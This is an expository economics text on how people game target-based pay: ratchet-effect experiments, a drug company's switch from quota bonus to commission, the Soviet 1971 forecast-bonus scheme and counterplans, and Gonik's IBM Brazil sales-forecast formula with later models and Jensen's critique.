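The first laboratory test, by Chaudhuri (1998), found almost no ratchet effect. Principals and agents dealt with each other for two periods, and principals didn't know which of two types of agent they had. Most agents revealed their type in the first period, although the principal could use it against them in the second, and principals often failed to do so. Charness and colleagues suspect that the game was too complicated and that the instructions didn't put it in a familiar setting.

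In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) simplified the game and presented it as a dispute between central planners and factory managers. They recruited Chinese students and working Chinese managers, and the sums at stake were large compared with their incomes. This time agents held back, though they took a while to learn what a good result would cost them.

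In that experiment, a fivefold increase in pay made people play significantly more strategically at the outset, so experiments with small stakes may understate how much people would game a scheme that set their salaries. Describing the game in terms of planners and factories, rather than abstractly, made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students, presumably because the managers recognized the situation from work. Fréchette reviewed experiments on different kinds of people and found that an effect usually has the same direction in each group, and that almost all the differences are in its size. Results from students are therefore a fair guide to whether managers would hold back, but a poor guide to how much they would.

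Charness and colleagues simplified the game further. They recruited 159 people, mostly engineering and business students in France, and gave each the role of a firm or a talented worker. The firm owns a food stand on campus and rents it to a worker, who keeps the takings. One worker in three is talented. A computer played the untalented workers, and the participants knew how it would behave.

In the first stage, the firm charges a rent of 15, and a talented worker chooses between high and low output. The firm sees the output but not the worker's type. It then sets a rent of either 30 or 66 for a second stage that lasts twice as long. Raising the rent has the same effect on a worker as raising a quota. Only talented workers can afford 66, so a firm that can't tell the worker's type does better to charge 30.

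| Talented worker's first-stage output | Pay in stage 1 | Rent if the firm draws the obvious conclusion | Pay in stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

The participants first played five rounds with only one stage, in which a talented worker has no reason to hide their talent. They then played 20 rounds with both stages, with a new partner each time. The experiment had three versions, and in two of them the participants had a choice of partner.

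| Version | High output when there is only one stage | High output in the first of two stages |
|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker | 93% | 38% |
| Two firms for each worker | 96% | 100% |
| Two workers for each firm | 100% | 88% |

With one firm for each worker, the ratchet effect was strong. Talented workers chose high output in 38% of first stages and 95% of second stages, when they no longer had a reason to hide their ability, so the lower first-stage output was almost certainly deliberate.

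Firms charged the higher rent after 92% of high outputs and 12% of low ones. At those rates, talented workers who hid their ability earned an average of about 88 over the two stages, compared with about 72 for those who didn't.

Nine of the 14 talented workers in this version learned to hide their talent, and nearly all the learning took place in the first ten rounds. Four others always chose high output, and one seemed to choose almost at random. A factory manager who gets a new target once a year would need ten years to go through ten rounds, although she would probably learn sooner from her colleagues.

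When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers stopped hiding their ability altogether. A firm that charged a rent of 66 could lose its worker to the other, so 70% of firms' offers after a high output stayed at 30. In 174 of 180 cases, the worker received at least one offer at the lower rent.

Competition between workers also removed most of the ratchet effect, because workers who hid their talent could no longer count on being kept on at the lower rent. After a low output, firms turned to the other worker first in 37% of cases, and they charged the higher rent in 46%. After a high output, they usually kept the worker but charged the higher rent 94% of the time. Assuming the choice of worker and the choice of rent were independent, a talented worker earned roughly 70 by producing the high output and 60 by hiding. The firms got full effort and kept most of the gains. Competition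 may therefore satisfy a principal, but it doesn't protect workers from higher targets.

Only 39 of the 159 participants played talented workers, and their choices were not fully independent because they met the same firms repeatedly. Still, talented workers chose low output 52% to 74% of the time in the three sessions with one firm for each worker, and at most 27% of the time in any session with competition.

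The stakes were small as well. A hundred units were worth €1, so a worker gained about 16 cents a round by hiding. Given how people responded to higher pay in the Chinese experiment, workers with more at stake would probably hide at least as often.

The simplicity of the game is a bigger limitation. The firms knew that exactly one worker in three was talented, and a high output proved that a worker was talented. Real principals have only a rough idea of what their agents could do, and a good result may be luck. In Hwang's model, such noise weakens the ratchet effect. Without clear odds, agents could also be slower to see what they stand to lose. The workers chose an output without making a forecast, so the experiment doesn't show whether a forecast bonus would strengthen or weaken the ratchet effect.

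### What happened when a drug company dropped its quota bonus

Workplace studies involve larger stakes and longer periods, but researchers have less control. For *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a large pharmaceutical company in an emerging economy to change how it paid its sales force. They followed 458 sales territories for 18 months before and 18 months after the change in October 2008. The company set the quotas, not the salespeople, so the study doesn't test a forecast bonus, but it does show what people do when their pay jumps at a target.

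Under the old plan, a salesperson received a lump sum of about 2.5% of the quarterly quota for reaching it, and nothing more for exceeding it. Under the new plan, the company cut the quota by 30% and paid a commission of 8.33% on sales above the new quota. The two plans paid the same amount for sales equal to the old quota.

| Quarterly sales, with the old quota at 100 | Lump-sum bonus | Commission |
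|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 4.17 |

Kishore and colleagues estimate that the commission raised sales per salesperson by about 24%. The gain was largest among the least productive groups, about 42% at the tenth percentile and 20% at the ninetieth. This fits their model, in which weaker salespeople make only a minimum effort under the old quota because they see no hope of reaching it, but work harder for a commission that starts at a lower level.

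The 24% estimate is uncertain. Average quarterly sales per person rose by only 10%, from 26.2 to 28.9 in the company's disguised units, in a market that had been growing by more than 10% a year. The 24% comes from adjusting for territory, calendar month, quota and team size, and when Kishore and colleagues left out the quota, the estimate rose to about 56%. They chose not to use a control group because they feared that salespeople would react to being treated differently from their colleagues. Every territory therefore changed plans in the same month, and no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the new plan from the effects of anything else that changed at the time.

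The evidence on timing is stronger because it compares groups under the same plan but at different distances from their quota. Under the lump-sum bonus, groups that had already met their quota after two months sold about 34% less than usual in the third month and about 36% more than usual in the month after. They seem to have delayed orders until the next quarter, when the orders would count toward a new bonus. This was quite easy because salespeople had some freedom to negotiate prices and credit terms with the pharmacies.

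Groups that had sold less than a third of their quota after two months also delayed sales. Their sales fell by about 27% in the last month and rose by about 18% in the next. The rise was smaller than the drop, so they had probably stopped trying as well, as Weitzman feared people would when a target is set too high. Groups that could still reach the quota with extra effort sold 5% more than usual in the last month and 11% less in the next, which suggests that they had brought orders forward.

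Under the commission plan, these games almost disappeared. Groups that had passed the quota early sold about 32% more than usual in the last month, and their sales did not dip afterwards. A forecast bonus would probably fall between the two plans, because it pays something for an extra sale now but more for one saved for the next forecast.

A drawback of the commission was that salespeople visited doctors less often. They called on pharmacies, which could place an order at once, and doctors, whose recommendations built up demand slowly. The company wanted both kinds of visit, but it could measure only sales. After the change, visits to doctors fell from 10.1 to 7.9 a day and visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. The salespeople reported these figures themselves, and managers spot-checked them.

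The lump-sum bonus had unexpectedly protected visits to doctors. Salespeople who had reached the quota had no reason to sell more that quarter, and they increased their visits from about 8 a day to 13. Under the commission plan, those who passed the quota cut their visits from 8.5 to 6.9. A forecast bonus would have the same weakness as the commission, since it rewards only output that the principal can measure, whether or not the agent forecast it. The usual advice to keep paying for results above the target therefore works best for people with one main task.

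Kishore and colleagues found no sign of a ratchet effect, but the company had tried to avoid one. Its managers knew that salespeople might hold back if a good quarter raised their next quota, so they left the most recent quarter's sales out of the formula. The quotas showed no sign of following those sales. The formula still included older results, sales across the company and industry, and features of the territory, so current effort could still affect later quotas, though less strongly.

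## The Soviet record after the 1971 reform

The Soviet government applied its 1971 scheme to all of industry, whereas the drug company changed the pay of one sales force. By Weitzman's account, no Soviet enterprise could opt out. The scheme was a very large trial of the forecast bonus, but it had no comparison group, and planners kept changing the rules while it ran.

### The reform of 1965

Until 1965 planners judged an enterprise mainly by the gross value of its output and paid large bonuses for exceeding the plan, so managers asked for low plans. Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002) describes the reform that prime minister Kosygin announced that year as an attempt to improve incentives without giving up central planning. Each enterprise would build up a bonus fund from its profits. An enterprise that volunteered for a higher target would receive an immediate bonus and a guarantee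 that planners would not inflate its later targets.

The rules that followed already contained part of a forecast bonus. According to Granick (1975), in *Soviet Introduction of New Technology*, a study prepared for the US Defense Department, a result above the annual plan added only 70% as much to the fund as the same result written into the plan. In the formula, α was 0.7 times β.

A Soviet study of 35 automotive enterprises, cited by Granick, suggests that the 1967 incentive rates did not encourage ambitious plans. If each enterprise had exactly met its plan, the rates would have given all of them roughly equal funds relative to their wage bills. But the enterprises beat their plans on average, and those with the lowest planned growth got the largest funds.

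The cause was the way planners set β. To equalize the funds, they paid more for each point of growth where the plan was modest. Suppose two enterprises would each receive 10% of their wage bill for meeting the plan. One has planned growth of 4%, so each point earns it 2.5% of wages. The other has planned growth of 10%, so each point earns it 1%. An enterprise that grows by 12% receives 24% of its wage bill under the first plan and 11.4% under the second, even though results above the plan earn only 70% of the usual rate.

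The order of the rates was therefore right within each enterprise, but a manager who negotiated a lower target also raised her β. In the one-year theory, bargaining over the target does not affect the best forecast, but this assumes that β stays the same. Granick expected the problem to get worse after 1970, because planners then explicitly tried to give similar enterprises equal funds for meeting their plans.

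Enterprises also could not rely on being paid. In 1968 higher authorities withheld 25% of the bonus funds that industrial enterprises had earned.

### What the 1971 rules added

The 1971 rules followed the formula that Weitzman analysed, with the overshoot and shortfall rates differing from the forecast rate by at least 30%. Planners were to set the targets, funds and rates for every year at the start of the five-year plan and not change them afterwards. For example, the tentative target for 1973 would be the 1973 figure in the 1971–75 plan, and the forecast would be the annual plan that the enterprise adopted for 1973. A good result in 1972 therefore could not raise any target before 1976.

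Joseph Berliner, an American specialist on Soviet industry, summed up the planned fund in a formula that Kushnirsky, in *Soviet Planning*, reproduces. In the letters used here it is

planned fund = B + W × [k₁(F₁ − T₁) + k₂(F₂ − T₂) + k₃(F₃ − T₃)]

W is the enterprise's wage bill in the last year before the five-year plan, and each k is the forecast rate for one indicator. The three indicators were the value of output, the profit rate and labor productivity. An enterprise could therefore lower its forecast on one indicator and make up the loss on another.

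Enterprises adopted the scheme slowly, and in 1976 Weitzman still saw reports of some changing over to it. Granick describes a first stage, from 1971 to 1973, that covered only ministries. Each ministry had a planned annual bonus fund, which rose or fell with its enterprises' growth. Enterprises came under five-year rules in 1973, but only within their ministry's total bonus fund.

By then these rules affected a substantial part of managers' pay. Granick (1978), in *Economic Innovation and Economic Management*, reports that bonuses rose from 8.9% of the earnings of industrial managers and professional staff in 1964 to about 27.5% in 1973. Bonuses were a smaller share of pay for ordinary employees. Adam (1979), in *Regulation of Bonuses*, puts bonuses at 5 to 12% of the enterprise wage bill across the Soviet bloc.

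### The manager's own bonus, and counterplans

Weitzman's formula describes the bonus fund of the whole enterprise. The top managers' own bonuses usually rose and fell with that fund, but Granick reports that they were to lose their bonuses entirely if the enterprise fell below plan on any one of the main indicators or overspent its wage fund.

This rule makes the best forecast much lower. Suppose the manager thinks any result from 100 to 140 units is equally likely, and has a tentative target of 100, a fund of 50 thousand roubles and rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Under the formula alone, her best forecast is 120. If she loses the whole bonus when she misses her forecast, her best forecast is 100, the most she can be sure of producing.

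Planners changed the incentive again in 1974 by introducing rules for counterplans. A counterplan was a second, higher plan that an enterprise could propose after receiving its official annual plan. Results above the official plan but within the counterplan earned the full rate instead of 70%. An enterprise that missed its counterplan lost nothing from its fund as long as it met the official plan. The table compares what the manager could expect to earn, in thousands of roubles, if her bonus rises and falls with the fund.

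| Forecast | 1971 formula | 1971 formula, but no bonus if she misses her forecast | 1974 counterplan above an official plan of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 110 | 66.3 | 52.9 | 66.6 |
| 120 | 67.0 | 38.5 | 68.5 |
| 130 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 69.6 |
| 140 | 64.0 | 0 | 70.0 |

Under the counterplan rules she should promise 140, the most she could make, because an extra promised unit can earn her 0.3 and never costs her anything. Planners had set γ equal to β in the formula. They learn only what she could make in a perfect year from a counterplan of 140.

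In practice, the factory manager could not promise whatever she liked, because higher authorities had to approve the counterplan. This limited exaggeration, but the officials knew less about the factory than she did. Under the rules, planning and supply bodies were also supposed to help enterprises get the extra inputs that a counterplan required, which gave her another reason to propose one and to exaggerate. She might still have hesitated if she expected planners to build this year's counterplan into next year's official plan.

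### How enterprises responded

It is hard to find reliable figures on how many enterprises proposed counterplans and by how much these exceeded the official plans. Writing in January 1975, Granick was skeptical of the counterplan rules but thought it too early to judge them. Most of the evidence on how enterprises responded is indirect.

The scheme was meant to raise annual plans above the five-year figures, but for 1973 at least four industrial ministries had annual targets below them. The authorities cut those ministries' bonus funds, as the rules required. So planners did sometimes apply the formula, though its incentive was not strong enough to keep those plans at the five-year level. The five-year figures may also have been too optimistic, in which case a lower annual plan was an honest forecast.

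Kushnirsky worked for almost 14 years at a research institute of Gosplan, the state planning committee, before emigrating to the United States in 1979. He writes that after the 1965 reform began to pay less for results above the plan, enterprises set even lower targets than before, because managers feared punishment for missing a higher plan and could make up for the lower rate by exceeding the plan by more.

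The first reason fits the table, since an extra 0.3 per unit matters little to a manager who loses her whole bonus if she misses the plan. The second fails if the rates are fixed, because she loses money on every unit she leaves out of the plan. It holds if a lower plan brings a higher rate per point of growth, as in the automotive study.

Kushnirsky gives no count of enterprises for this claim, but Gosplan's actions support it. In the late 1960s Gosplan began looking for a way to measure whether an enterprise's plan was "intensive" enough, meaning that it made good use of the enterprise's capacity. Kushnirsky's institute did much of the work. Researchers tried various combinations of labor productivity and capacity use without success, and under the instructions Gosplan adopted in 1980, officials still had to choose among the familiar indicators for each industry. Gosplan would have had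 little need for such a measure if enterprises had been volunteering ambitious plans.

### Did the ratchet defeat the scheme?

Many accounts blame the ratchet effect. Granick reports that Soviet writers unanimously agreed that managers pressed for low plans and then avoided beating them by much, so that their pleas for low plans stayed believable. Managers had good reason to think ahead, since most had stayed in their posts for long periods since the mid-1950s. Granick points out that American companies behaved similarly. Between 1951 and 1961, defense contractors voluntarily gave the government more than $1 billion in price cuts and refunds, and some said they did so because high profits on one contract led to tougher bargaining over the next.

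Planners don't seem to have kept the promise of fixed five-year targets, which should have weakened the ratchet. In 1978 Granick found no serious evidence that individual enterprises had five-year plans with figures for each year. Ministries did have such plans, but in a statistical analysis of 1971–75, the five-year figure for a given year had no independent effect on the sales plan the ministry received for that year.

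This evidence shows that planners ignored the five-year figures, but not that they raised targets after good results, as the ratchet explanation requires. Granick had tested for such increases using data on industrial ministries from the early 1950s. If planners raise targets sharply after a good year, a ministry that beats its plan by a wide margin should do worse against the next one. Granick found instead that ministries that did well against one plan tended to do well against the next.

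The test cannot rule out a ratchet. Some ministries may have had easy plans every year. If managers were already holding back to avoid higher targets, few enterprises would have beaten their plans by enough for planners to react. The test also covers ministries, while Soviet complaints were about enterprises, for which he had no statistics.

Granick and Kushnirsky also disagree about what managers did. Granick describes managers who avoided beating the plan by too much because they feared it would raise their next target, while Kushnirsky describes managers who chose a low plan so that they could beat it by a lot. If Kushnirsky's description fits many enterprises, something other than fear of this ratchet held their forecasts down. A manager who fears only missing her plan will forecast 100 and still make 120 in an average year, because each unit above the plan earns 0.7. A manager who fears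 the ratchet will forecast 100 and stop soon after reaching it. Records of plans and results for a few hundred enterprises, together with an independent estimate of their capacity, could help to tell these two kinds of manager apart.

The ratchet is therefore a plausible cause of low forecasts, but the rule on top managers' bonuses would have produced them even if planners had never raised a target.

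### Other things that went wrong

The best-known case of officials breaking promises about money, at the Shchekino chemical works, did not involve a forecast bonus. From 1967 the works could cut its workforce and share the saved wages among those who stayed, provided it met its output plan. Harrison reports that it cut its workforce by about 15% within three years and more than doubled output per worker. Officials then changed the rules repeatedly and took back the savings. Plan fulfilment and morale fell during the 1970s, and by the early 1980s the works was reportedly failing. Thousands of other enterprises officially adopted the Shchekino system, but many did so only on paper. Managers elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that revealing spare capacity was unwise.

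The ministries' fixed totals caused a less obvious form of the same problem. If a ministry's enterprises together earned more than its total fund, the authorities would recover the difference by reducing what enterprises could earn the next year. The harm to incentives depended on which enterprises lost the money. The manager who can make exactly 120 units earns 70 by forecasting 120 and 64 by forecasting 100. If the ministry cuts every fund by a quarter, she still gains 4.5 by forecasting 120. But if it caps funds at 60 to keep enterprises roughly equal, she earns 60 with either forecast. Weitzman noted that Soviet authorities had in the past adjusted incentive schemes to narrow the gaps between enterprises, and that doing so systematically would defeat the purpose of the incentives.

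**Too many indicators, and changes to them.** A manager who must meet three targets, each with an 80% chance of success, meets all three only about half the time if they are independent. Real indicators move together, so her chances would be better than that, but each added target is a reason to forecast lower on all of them. And planners kept adding targets. By Granick's and Kushnirsky's accounts:

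- in 1972 they began to adjust the fund for overspending or underspending on wages
- in 1973 they tied part of the fund in the electrical equipment industry to how modern its products were
- later in the decade they reduced funds for missed deliveries
- in 1979 a new resolution replaced sales revenue as the main basis for the funds with labor productivity, quality and deliveries

The rates for a given indicator differed between enterprises in the same industry and changed substantially over time, so few enterprises can have worked under the same formula for five years.

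Some indicators were poor measures of management. Adam (1973), in *The incentive system in the USSR*, called the 1965 reform abortive and pointed to defects in the profitability indicator, which determined about 60% of industrial bonus funds in 1968–70. Kushnirsky writes that in the garment industry the most profitable enterprises were about four times as profitable as the least, and that sales growth depended on the quality and price of the fabric rather than on the quality of management.

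Because the indicators were in roubles, an enterprise could also meet its forecast without producing what its customers needed. A tractor factory waiting for gearboxes, for example, would have learned little from a gearbox plant's accurate forecast of its sales revenue. Planners tended to underestimate price rises, so an enterprise could reach its sales figure while making fewer goods. Planners later began subtracting missed deliveries from the sales that counted toward the bonus, which cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles in 1979 but had little effect on deliveries.

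**Shortages of inputs.** An enterprise often learned what materials it would receive only after the year had begun, and then had to change its production plan. Each change altered the supplies of its customers, who then had to change their own plans. A manager's forecast of her output therefore depended partly on what she expected other factories to send her. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text on the 1965 reform, lists supply organizations that "continued to work as before" among the things that weakened the reform.

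This uncertainty would lower even honest forecasts. If the manager still expects to make 120 on average but now thinks any result from 80 to 160 is possible, her best forecast falls from 100 to 80, the most she can now be sure of making, because she loses her whole bonus if she misses her forecast. Planners who saw a forecast of 80 from a factory that usually made 120 would probably have suspected slack.

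Harrison describes evidence that planners increasingly achieved full plan fulfilment by lowering the plans. Soviet officials called this "fulfilling the plan with the plan". If a ministry lowers the forecast to match a poor result, the manager pays no shortfall penalty. She then has less incentive to forecast carefully, for the same reason that counterplans gave her no incentive to do so.

Weitzman mentions sporadic reports of enterprises that had trouble understanding or carrying out the procedure, and of planners who were unsure how strictly to apply the formula when something unforeseen happened. This confusion may have mattered in the first years, but there is too little evidence to give it much weight. Managers also did not need to understand the formula to know that they would lose the bonus if they missed the plan.

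### Judging without a comparison group

Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" in 1976 and said a final judgment would have to wait until people saw how it worked in practice. By 1978 Granick considered the attempt to reduce the ratchet a failure, although he thought planners had succeeded in using bonuses to steer managers among several objectives.

National growth figures cannot show whether the 1971 scheme helped or hurt the Soviet economy. The US Central Intelligence Agency estimated that Soviet national income grew by 4.9% a year in 1965–70, 3.0% in 1970–75 and 1.9% in 1975–80. But the Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1950s, and growth also slowed in the West after 1973, so the scheme may not have caused the fall. Harrison likewise says there is "no evidence either way" on whether the 1965 reform raised or reduced growth.

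The right measure of the scheme is the gap between each enterprise's plan and its result, compared with the gap under the old rules. A national trend would be a poor measure even if nothing else had changed, because a forecast bonus should make plans more accurate and could do so without raising output. The gap is still hard to interpret, since a manager who holds back output can hit a low forecast exactly. Enterprises also had an incentive to distort the results they reported. Kushnirsky writes that managers often had to conceal the facts, and sometimes break the law, to meet their plans.

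The scheme was compulsory, so every enterprise eventually switched to it, but some switched years later than others. If records of individual enterprises survive, a historian could compare those that switched in 1971 or 1972 with those in the same industry that switched in 1974 or 1975. The comparison would be fair only if ministries did not choose their best-run enterprises to go first. Even then, it would test the scheme as ministries ran it, with withheld funds and revised targets, and not the version in Weitzman's model, in which planners keep their promises for five years.

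## The IBM Brazil sales bonus and company budgets

Jacob Gonik's scheme for IBM Brazil, which he described in a 1978 article in *Harvard Business Review*, was much simpler than the Soviet one. A salesperson could work out her bonus from three numbers. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, a 2005 study by Fangruo Chen of Columbia Business School, quotes Gonik on what managers want from sales pay. They want to pay people for how much they sell, reward effort even from those "in tough areas where they will sell less", and learn from the field how much the market could buy.

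### Gonik's formula

The company sets an objective (O) for each territory, which serves as the tentative target. The salesperson then forecasts her sales (F), and at the end of the period the company counts what she actually sold (A). If B is the bonus for forecasting the objective and selling exactly that much, the usual statement of the formula is:

- if A equals F, bonus = B × F/O
- if A is more than F, bonus = B × (A + F)/2O
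- if A is less than F, bonus = B × (3A − F)/2O

Chen writes the scheme in a general form, with a forecast rate, a lower rate for sales above the forecast and a higher rate for sales that fall short. The formula fits that form, with a forecast rate of B/O, an overshoot rate of half that and a shortfall rate of one and a half times that. If the forecast rate is 1, the other two are 0.5 and 1.5, a wider spread than the 0.7 and 1.3 that satisfied the Soviet standards.

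Salespeople could read their bonuses from a grid with the forecast along one side and actual sales along the other, both as percentages of the objective. The formula gives each entry in the grid as a percentage of B.

| Sales, as % of objective | Forecast 50% | Forecast 100% | Forecast 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100% | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| 150% | 100 | 125 | 150 |

The bonus in each row is highest where the forecast matches the sales. It also rises with sales down each column, so a salesperson who has already made her forecast still earns more by selling more.

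Suppose the objective is 100 units, B is $1,000, and the salesperson knows she will sell 120. She earns $1,200 if she forecasts 120, and $1,100 if she forecasts either 100 or 140. A forecast of 80 or 160 earns her $1,000. All of these figures come from one expression:

bonus = (B/O) × (A − half the gap between F and A)

Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of $10 on each unit she sells and loses $5 for each unit by which her forecast was wrong. The penalty is the same whether she forecasts too high or too low, so if she is unsure of her sales and doesn't mind risk, her best forecast is her median estimate, the number she thinks her sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

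A company that depends on a few large orders can get too low a total by adding up medians, whereas the ministry got too high a total when its factories' presses might break. If 20 salespeople are each sure of selling 100 units and each have a 30% chance of an order for 50 more, their honest forecasts add up to 2,000 units, but they will sell 2,300 on average.

### Who sets the objective?

Dividing by the objective lets the scheme reward effort in poor territories. Someone who sells 60 units against an objective of 50 earns the same as someone who sells 240 against an objective of 200. But to set fair objectives, the company had to know how much each territory could sell, and it asked for forecasts partly because it didn't know.

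The objective also matters more to the salesperson than the forecast. If she can negotiate it down from 100 to 80, with the same $1,000 attached, selling 120 units earns her $1,500 instead of $1,200. A forecast wrong by 20 units costs her only $100. In Weitzman's formula, a lower tentative target adds a fixed amount to the bonus, but here a lower objective also raises the commission, from $10 a unit to $12.50. The 1965 Soviet reform had a similar flaw, because planners paid more for each point of growth when the plan was modest.

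A ratchet would make this worse. If the company raises next year's objective by half the amount by which this year's forecast exceeded the old objective, an honest forecast of 120 costs her $109 in each year the higher objective lasts, while forecasting 100 would cost her $100 once.

Gonik, who proposed the scheme, reported that it succeeded at IBM Brazil. He had no comparison group, so better sales or forecasts after the change could have had other causes, and he published no data that others could check. It is also unclear how IBM set later objectives, so it is hard to tell whether salespeople had a reason to hold back. A useful record would show forecasts, sales and objectives for each territory over several years, including some before the change.

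### How salespeople respond, and what the company earns

Mantrala and Raman (1990) turned Gonik's idea into a formal model in *Analysis of a Sales Force Incentive Plan for Accurate Sales Forecasting and Performance*. They studied how a salesperson who is uncertain about her sales would respond to the plan, and used this to suggest guidelines for setting the rates. They concentrated on the salesperson's decision, and Chen added the company's side, including the cost of making too many or too few units.

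In Chen's model, sales are the sum of the salesperson's effort, the state of her market and luck. Only she knows whether the market is strong or weak. She chooses her forecast and effort before she knows her luck. Chen finds that the forecast rate alone determines how hard she works. If she plans to sell one more unit, she can raise her forecast by one unit too, which leaves her likely error unchanged. The extra unit then earns her the forecast rate, so she keeps working until the effort of selling another unit would outweigh that rate.

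She therefore works equally hard in both markets, and her forecast is higher in the strong market by exactly the difference between the two. The company can tell from the forecast which market she has, and then chooses how much to make. If it makes too much, it sells the surplus at a low price, and if it makes too little, it pays for an expensive emergency run.

Chen compared Gonik's scheme with a single commission plan and with a menu of straight-line contracts in 81 numerical cases, which varied the two markets, the amount of luck, the salesperson's dislike of risk and the cost of production. Chen set the best possible rates for each scheme in each case, so the comparison tests the shape of Gonik's scheme, not the rates he used. On average, the company earned 3.97% less with the single commission plan than with Gonik's scheme, 4.27% less with Gonik's scheme than with the menu, and 8.82%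 less with the menu than it would if it could see both the market and the salesperson's effort.

One of the 81 cases shows where these gaps come from. Suppose the product would sell 2,000 units in a weak market and 3,000 in a strong one without selling effort, the two markets are equally likely, and each sale brings a margin of $1 before subtracting pay and the cost of making the wrong quantity. Chen's formulas then give roughly these results.

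| Pay scheme | Extra sales from effort, weak market | Extra sales from effort, strong market | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sees market and effort | 1,000 | 1,000 | $2,820 |
| Menu of straight-line contracts | 0 | 800 | $2,520 |
| Gonik's scheme, best rates | 400–500 | 400–500 | $2,420–2,450 |
| Single commission plan | 400 | 400 | $2,340 |

Gonik's scheme beats the single commission plan mainly because the company learns which market it faces and makes about the right quantity. The menu does better still by paying a flat salary in the weak market. This gives up on motivating effort there, but the company no longer has to pay salespeople in strong markets extra to reveal that their market is strong.

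Chen made the two markets equally likely and set them so far apart that the best menu pays no commission in the weak market in any of the 81 cases. The menu's advantage therefore depends on abandoning one of Gonik's aims, rewarding effort in tough areas. A company that wanted to keep its salespeople in those areas working would gain less from the menu than these averages suggest. Chen also found that the menu's advantage shrinks when the two markets are more alike, when luck matters more and when the salesperson dislikes risk more.

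Gonik's scheme is also easier to run. By Chen's count, each new territory adds one number to the scheme, the objective, but adds two numbers to the menu for each possible state of its market. A company with 50 territories and two possible market states in each would need 50 objectives or 200 menu terms.

Chen also tried a version of Gonik's scheme in which the bonus for an accurate forecast rises along a curve, so that salespeople in different markets work at different rates. In preliminary tests, this version closed little of the gap between Gonik's scheme and the menu, though Chen expected it to do better if the market could be in more than two states.

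### When stock has to match demand

Salespeople in Chen's model bear none of the cost when the company makes the wrong quantity. In *Optimal Salesforce Compensation with Supply–Demand Mismatch Costs*, Xiao and Xiao (2020) studied the best pay scheme for a company with limited stock when such errors are expensive. They found that when demand is uncertain, a menu of linear contracts is no longer enough, and the best scheme adds a penalty for forecast error.

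Song, Lai and Xiao reach a different conclusion in *Optimal Salesforce Compensation with General Demand and Operational Considerations*, although Wenqiang Xiao co-wrote both papers. They find that the company can keep the menu if it adjusts the terms. It pays lower commissions, because an extra customer is worth less to a company that may have run out of stock, and it changes the fixed payments according to the inventory it plans to hold. If the salesperson orders the stock herself, her pay must also depend on how much she orders. Both papers build the cost of a mismatch into the pay terms, but they differ on whether this requires a separate penalty for a wrong forecast.

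A penalty for forecast errors can also give a salesperson a reason to gather information. Suppose she thinks any sales figure from 50 to 150 units is equally likely. At $5 per unit of error, her best forecast of 100 costs her $125 on average. If she could learn from a week of customer calls which half of the range her sales will fall in, she could forecast 75 or 125 and cut the expected penalty to $62.50. A plain commission would pay her nothing for making those calls. Song and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which Chen and others found that a forecast-based contract can outperform a menu of straight-line contracts when the salesperson has to gather information as well as sell.

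Under Gonik's formula, a salesperson submits only one number, but a company deciding how much to stock also needs to know how sure the salesperson is. Two people may both forecast 100, one expecting sales between 90 and 110 and the other between 50 and 150. With an objective of 100, the first can expect a bonus of $975 and the second $875, so the scheme rewards the better forecaster. But because their forecasts are identical, the company would need several results to tell them apart.

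In *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand*, salespeople report the probability of every sales figure. The paper shows that a company can get honest reports from salespeople who differ in forecasting skill, provided that the forecasts of each type of salesperson are about equally precise. But the pay that achieves this may fall in places as sales rise, and a salesperson would then gain by hiding a sale. If salespeople differ only in how well they forecast, the company can still get honest reports with pay that always rises with sales.

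### Jensen's case against paying for targets

Jensen would leave targets and forecasts out of pay. In the executive bonus plan he takes as typical, a manager gets no bonus until she reaches about 80% of her budget. She then gets a lump sum, plus a bonus that rises until she reaches about 120%. If she is just below 80%, she gains by pulling sales forward from next year. Jensen describes a manufacturer that shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at great expense so that it could book the sales in time. If she is sure to miss 80%, she gains by moving costs into this year, since a worse result doesn't reduce her pay. Near 120%, she holds sales back.

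He traces these games to bends and jumps in the line that relates pay to results. In January 2001 Chrysler began to pay its dealers by the share of a monthly sales target they reached:

- below about 75%, nothing
- from there to 99%, $150 a car
- from 100% to just under 110%, $250 a car
- above 110%, $500 a car

A dealer with a target of 100 who sold 90 cars in April and 90 in May would earn $27,000. If he moved 22 of the April sales into May, he would earn $56,000. Chrysler's sales fell 18% that April, while the industry's fell about 10%. The company's chief executive said that dealers who feared missing the target had ordered fewer cars.

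Gonik's bonus has no jumps, but it bends at the forecast, so Jensen's objection applies to it in a milder form. Suppose a salesperson has forecast 100 units for each of the next two quarters and can see that she will sell 110 in the first and 90 in the second. Each order she delays lowers her first-quarter bonus by $5 and raises her second-quarter bonus by $15, so delaying ten orders raises her total bonus by $100. Jensen points out that a line that bends this way rewards people for making their results look steadier. The delay also makes customers wait longer and makes both forecasts look perfect to the company.

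A straight line removes that incentive, but the company still has to decide where the line starts and how steep it is, and Jensen admits this is hard. If the company moves the line after a good year, people hold back, as they would if it raised Gonik's objective. Jensen recommends setting the line several years ahead, based on long-term growth projections, and concedes that there is probably no perfect solution.

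Many managers would object that people work harder when they have a demanding goal. Jensen cites a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke of more than 500 studies of goal setting, about 90% of which found a benefit. One survey found an average improvement of 16% in real organizations. Jensen replies that such studies rarely measure the costs of gaming, and that laboratory studies are too short for people to learn how to game a target. He believes the costs usually exceed the benefits but acknowledges that there is no good statistical evidence on the question.

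Kishore and colleagues studied a drug company whose sales rose after it replaced a lump-sum bonus with a commission, which gives Jensen's proposal some support. But the commission began only at a threshold, so it was not the straight-line pay Jensen proposes, and the study did not measure how accurate the salespeople's forecasts were.

### Commissions and inflated forecasts

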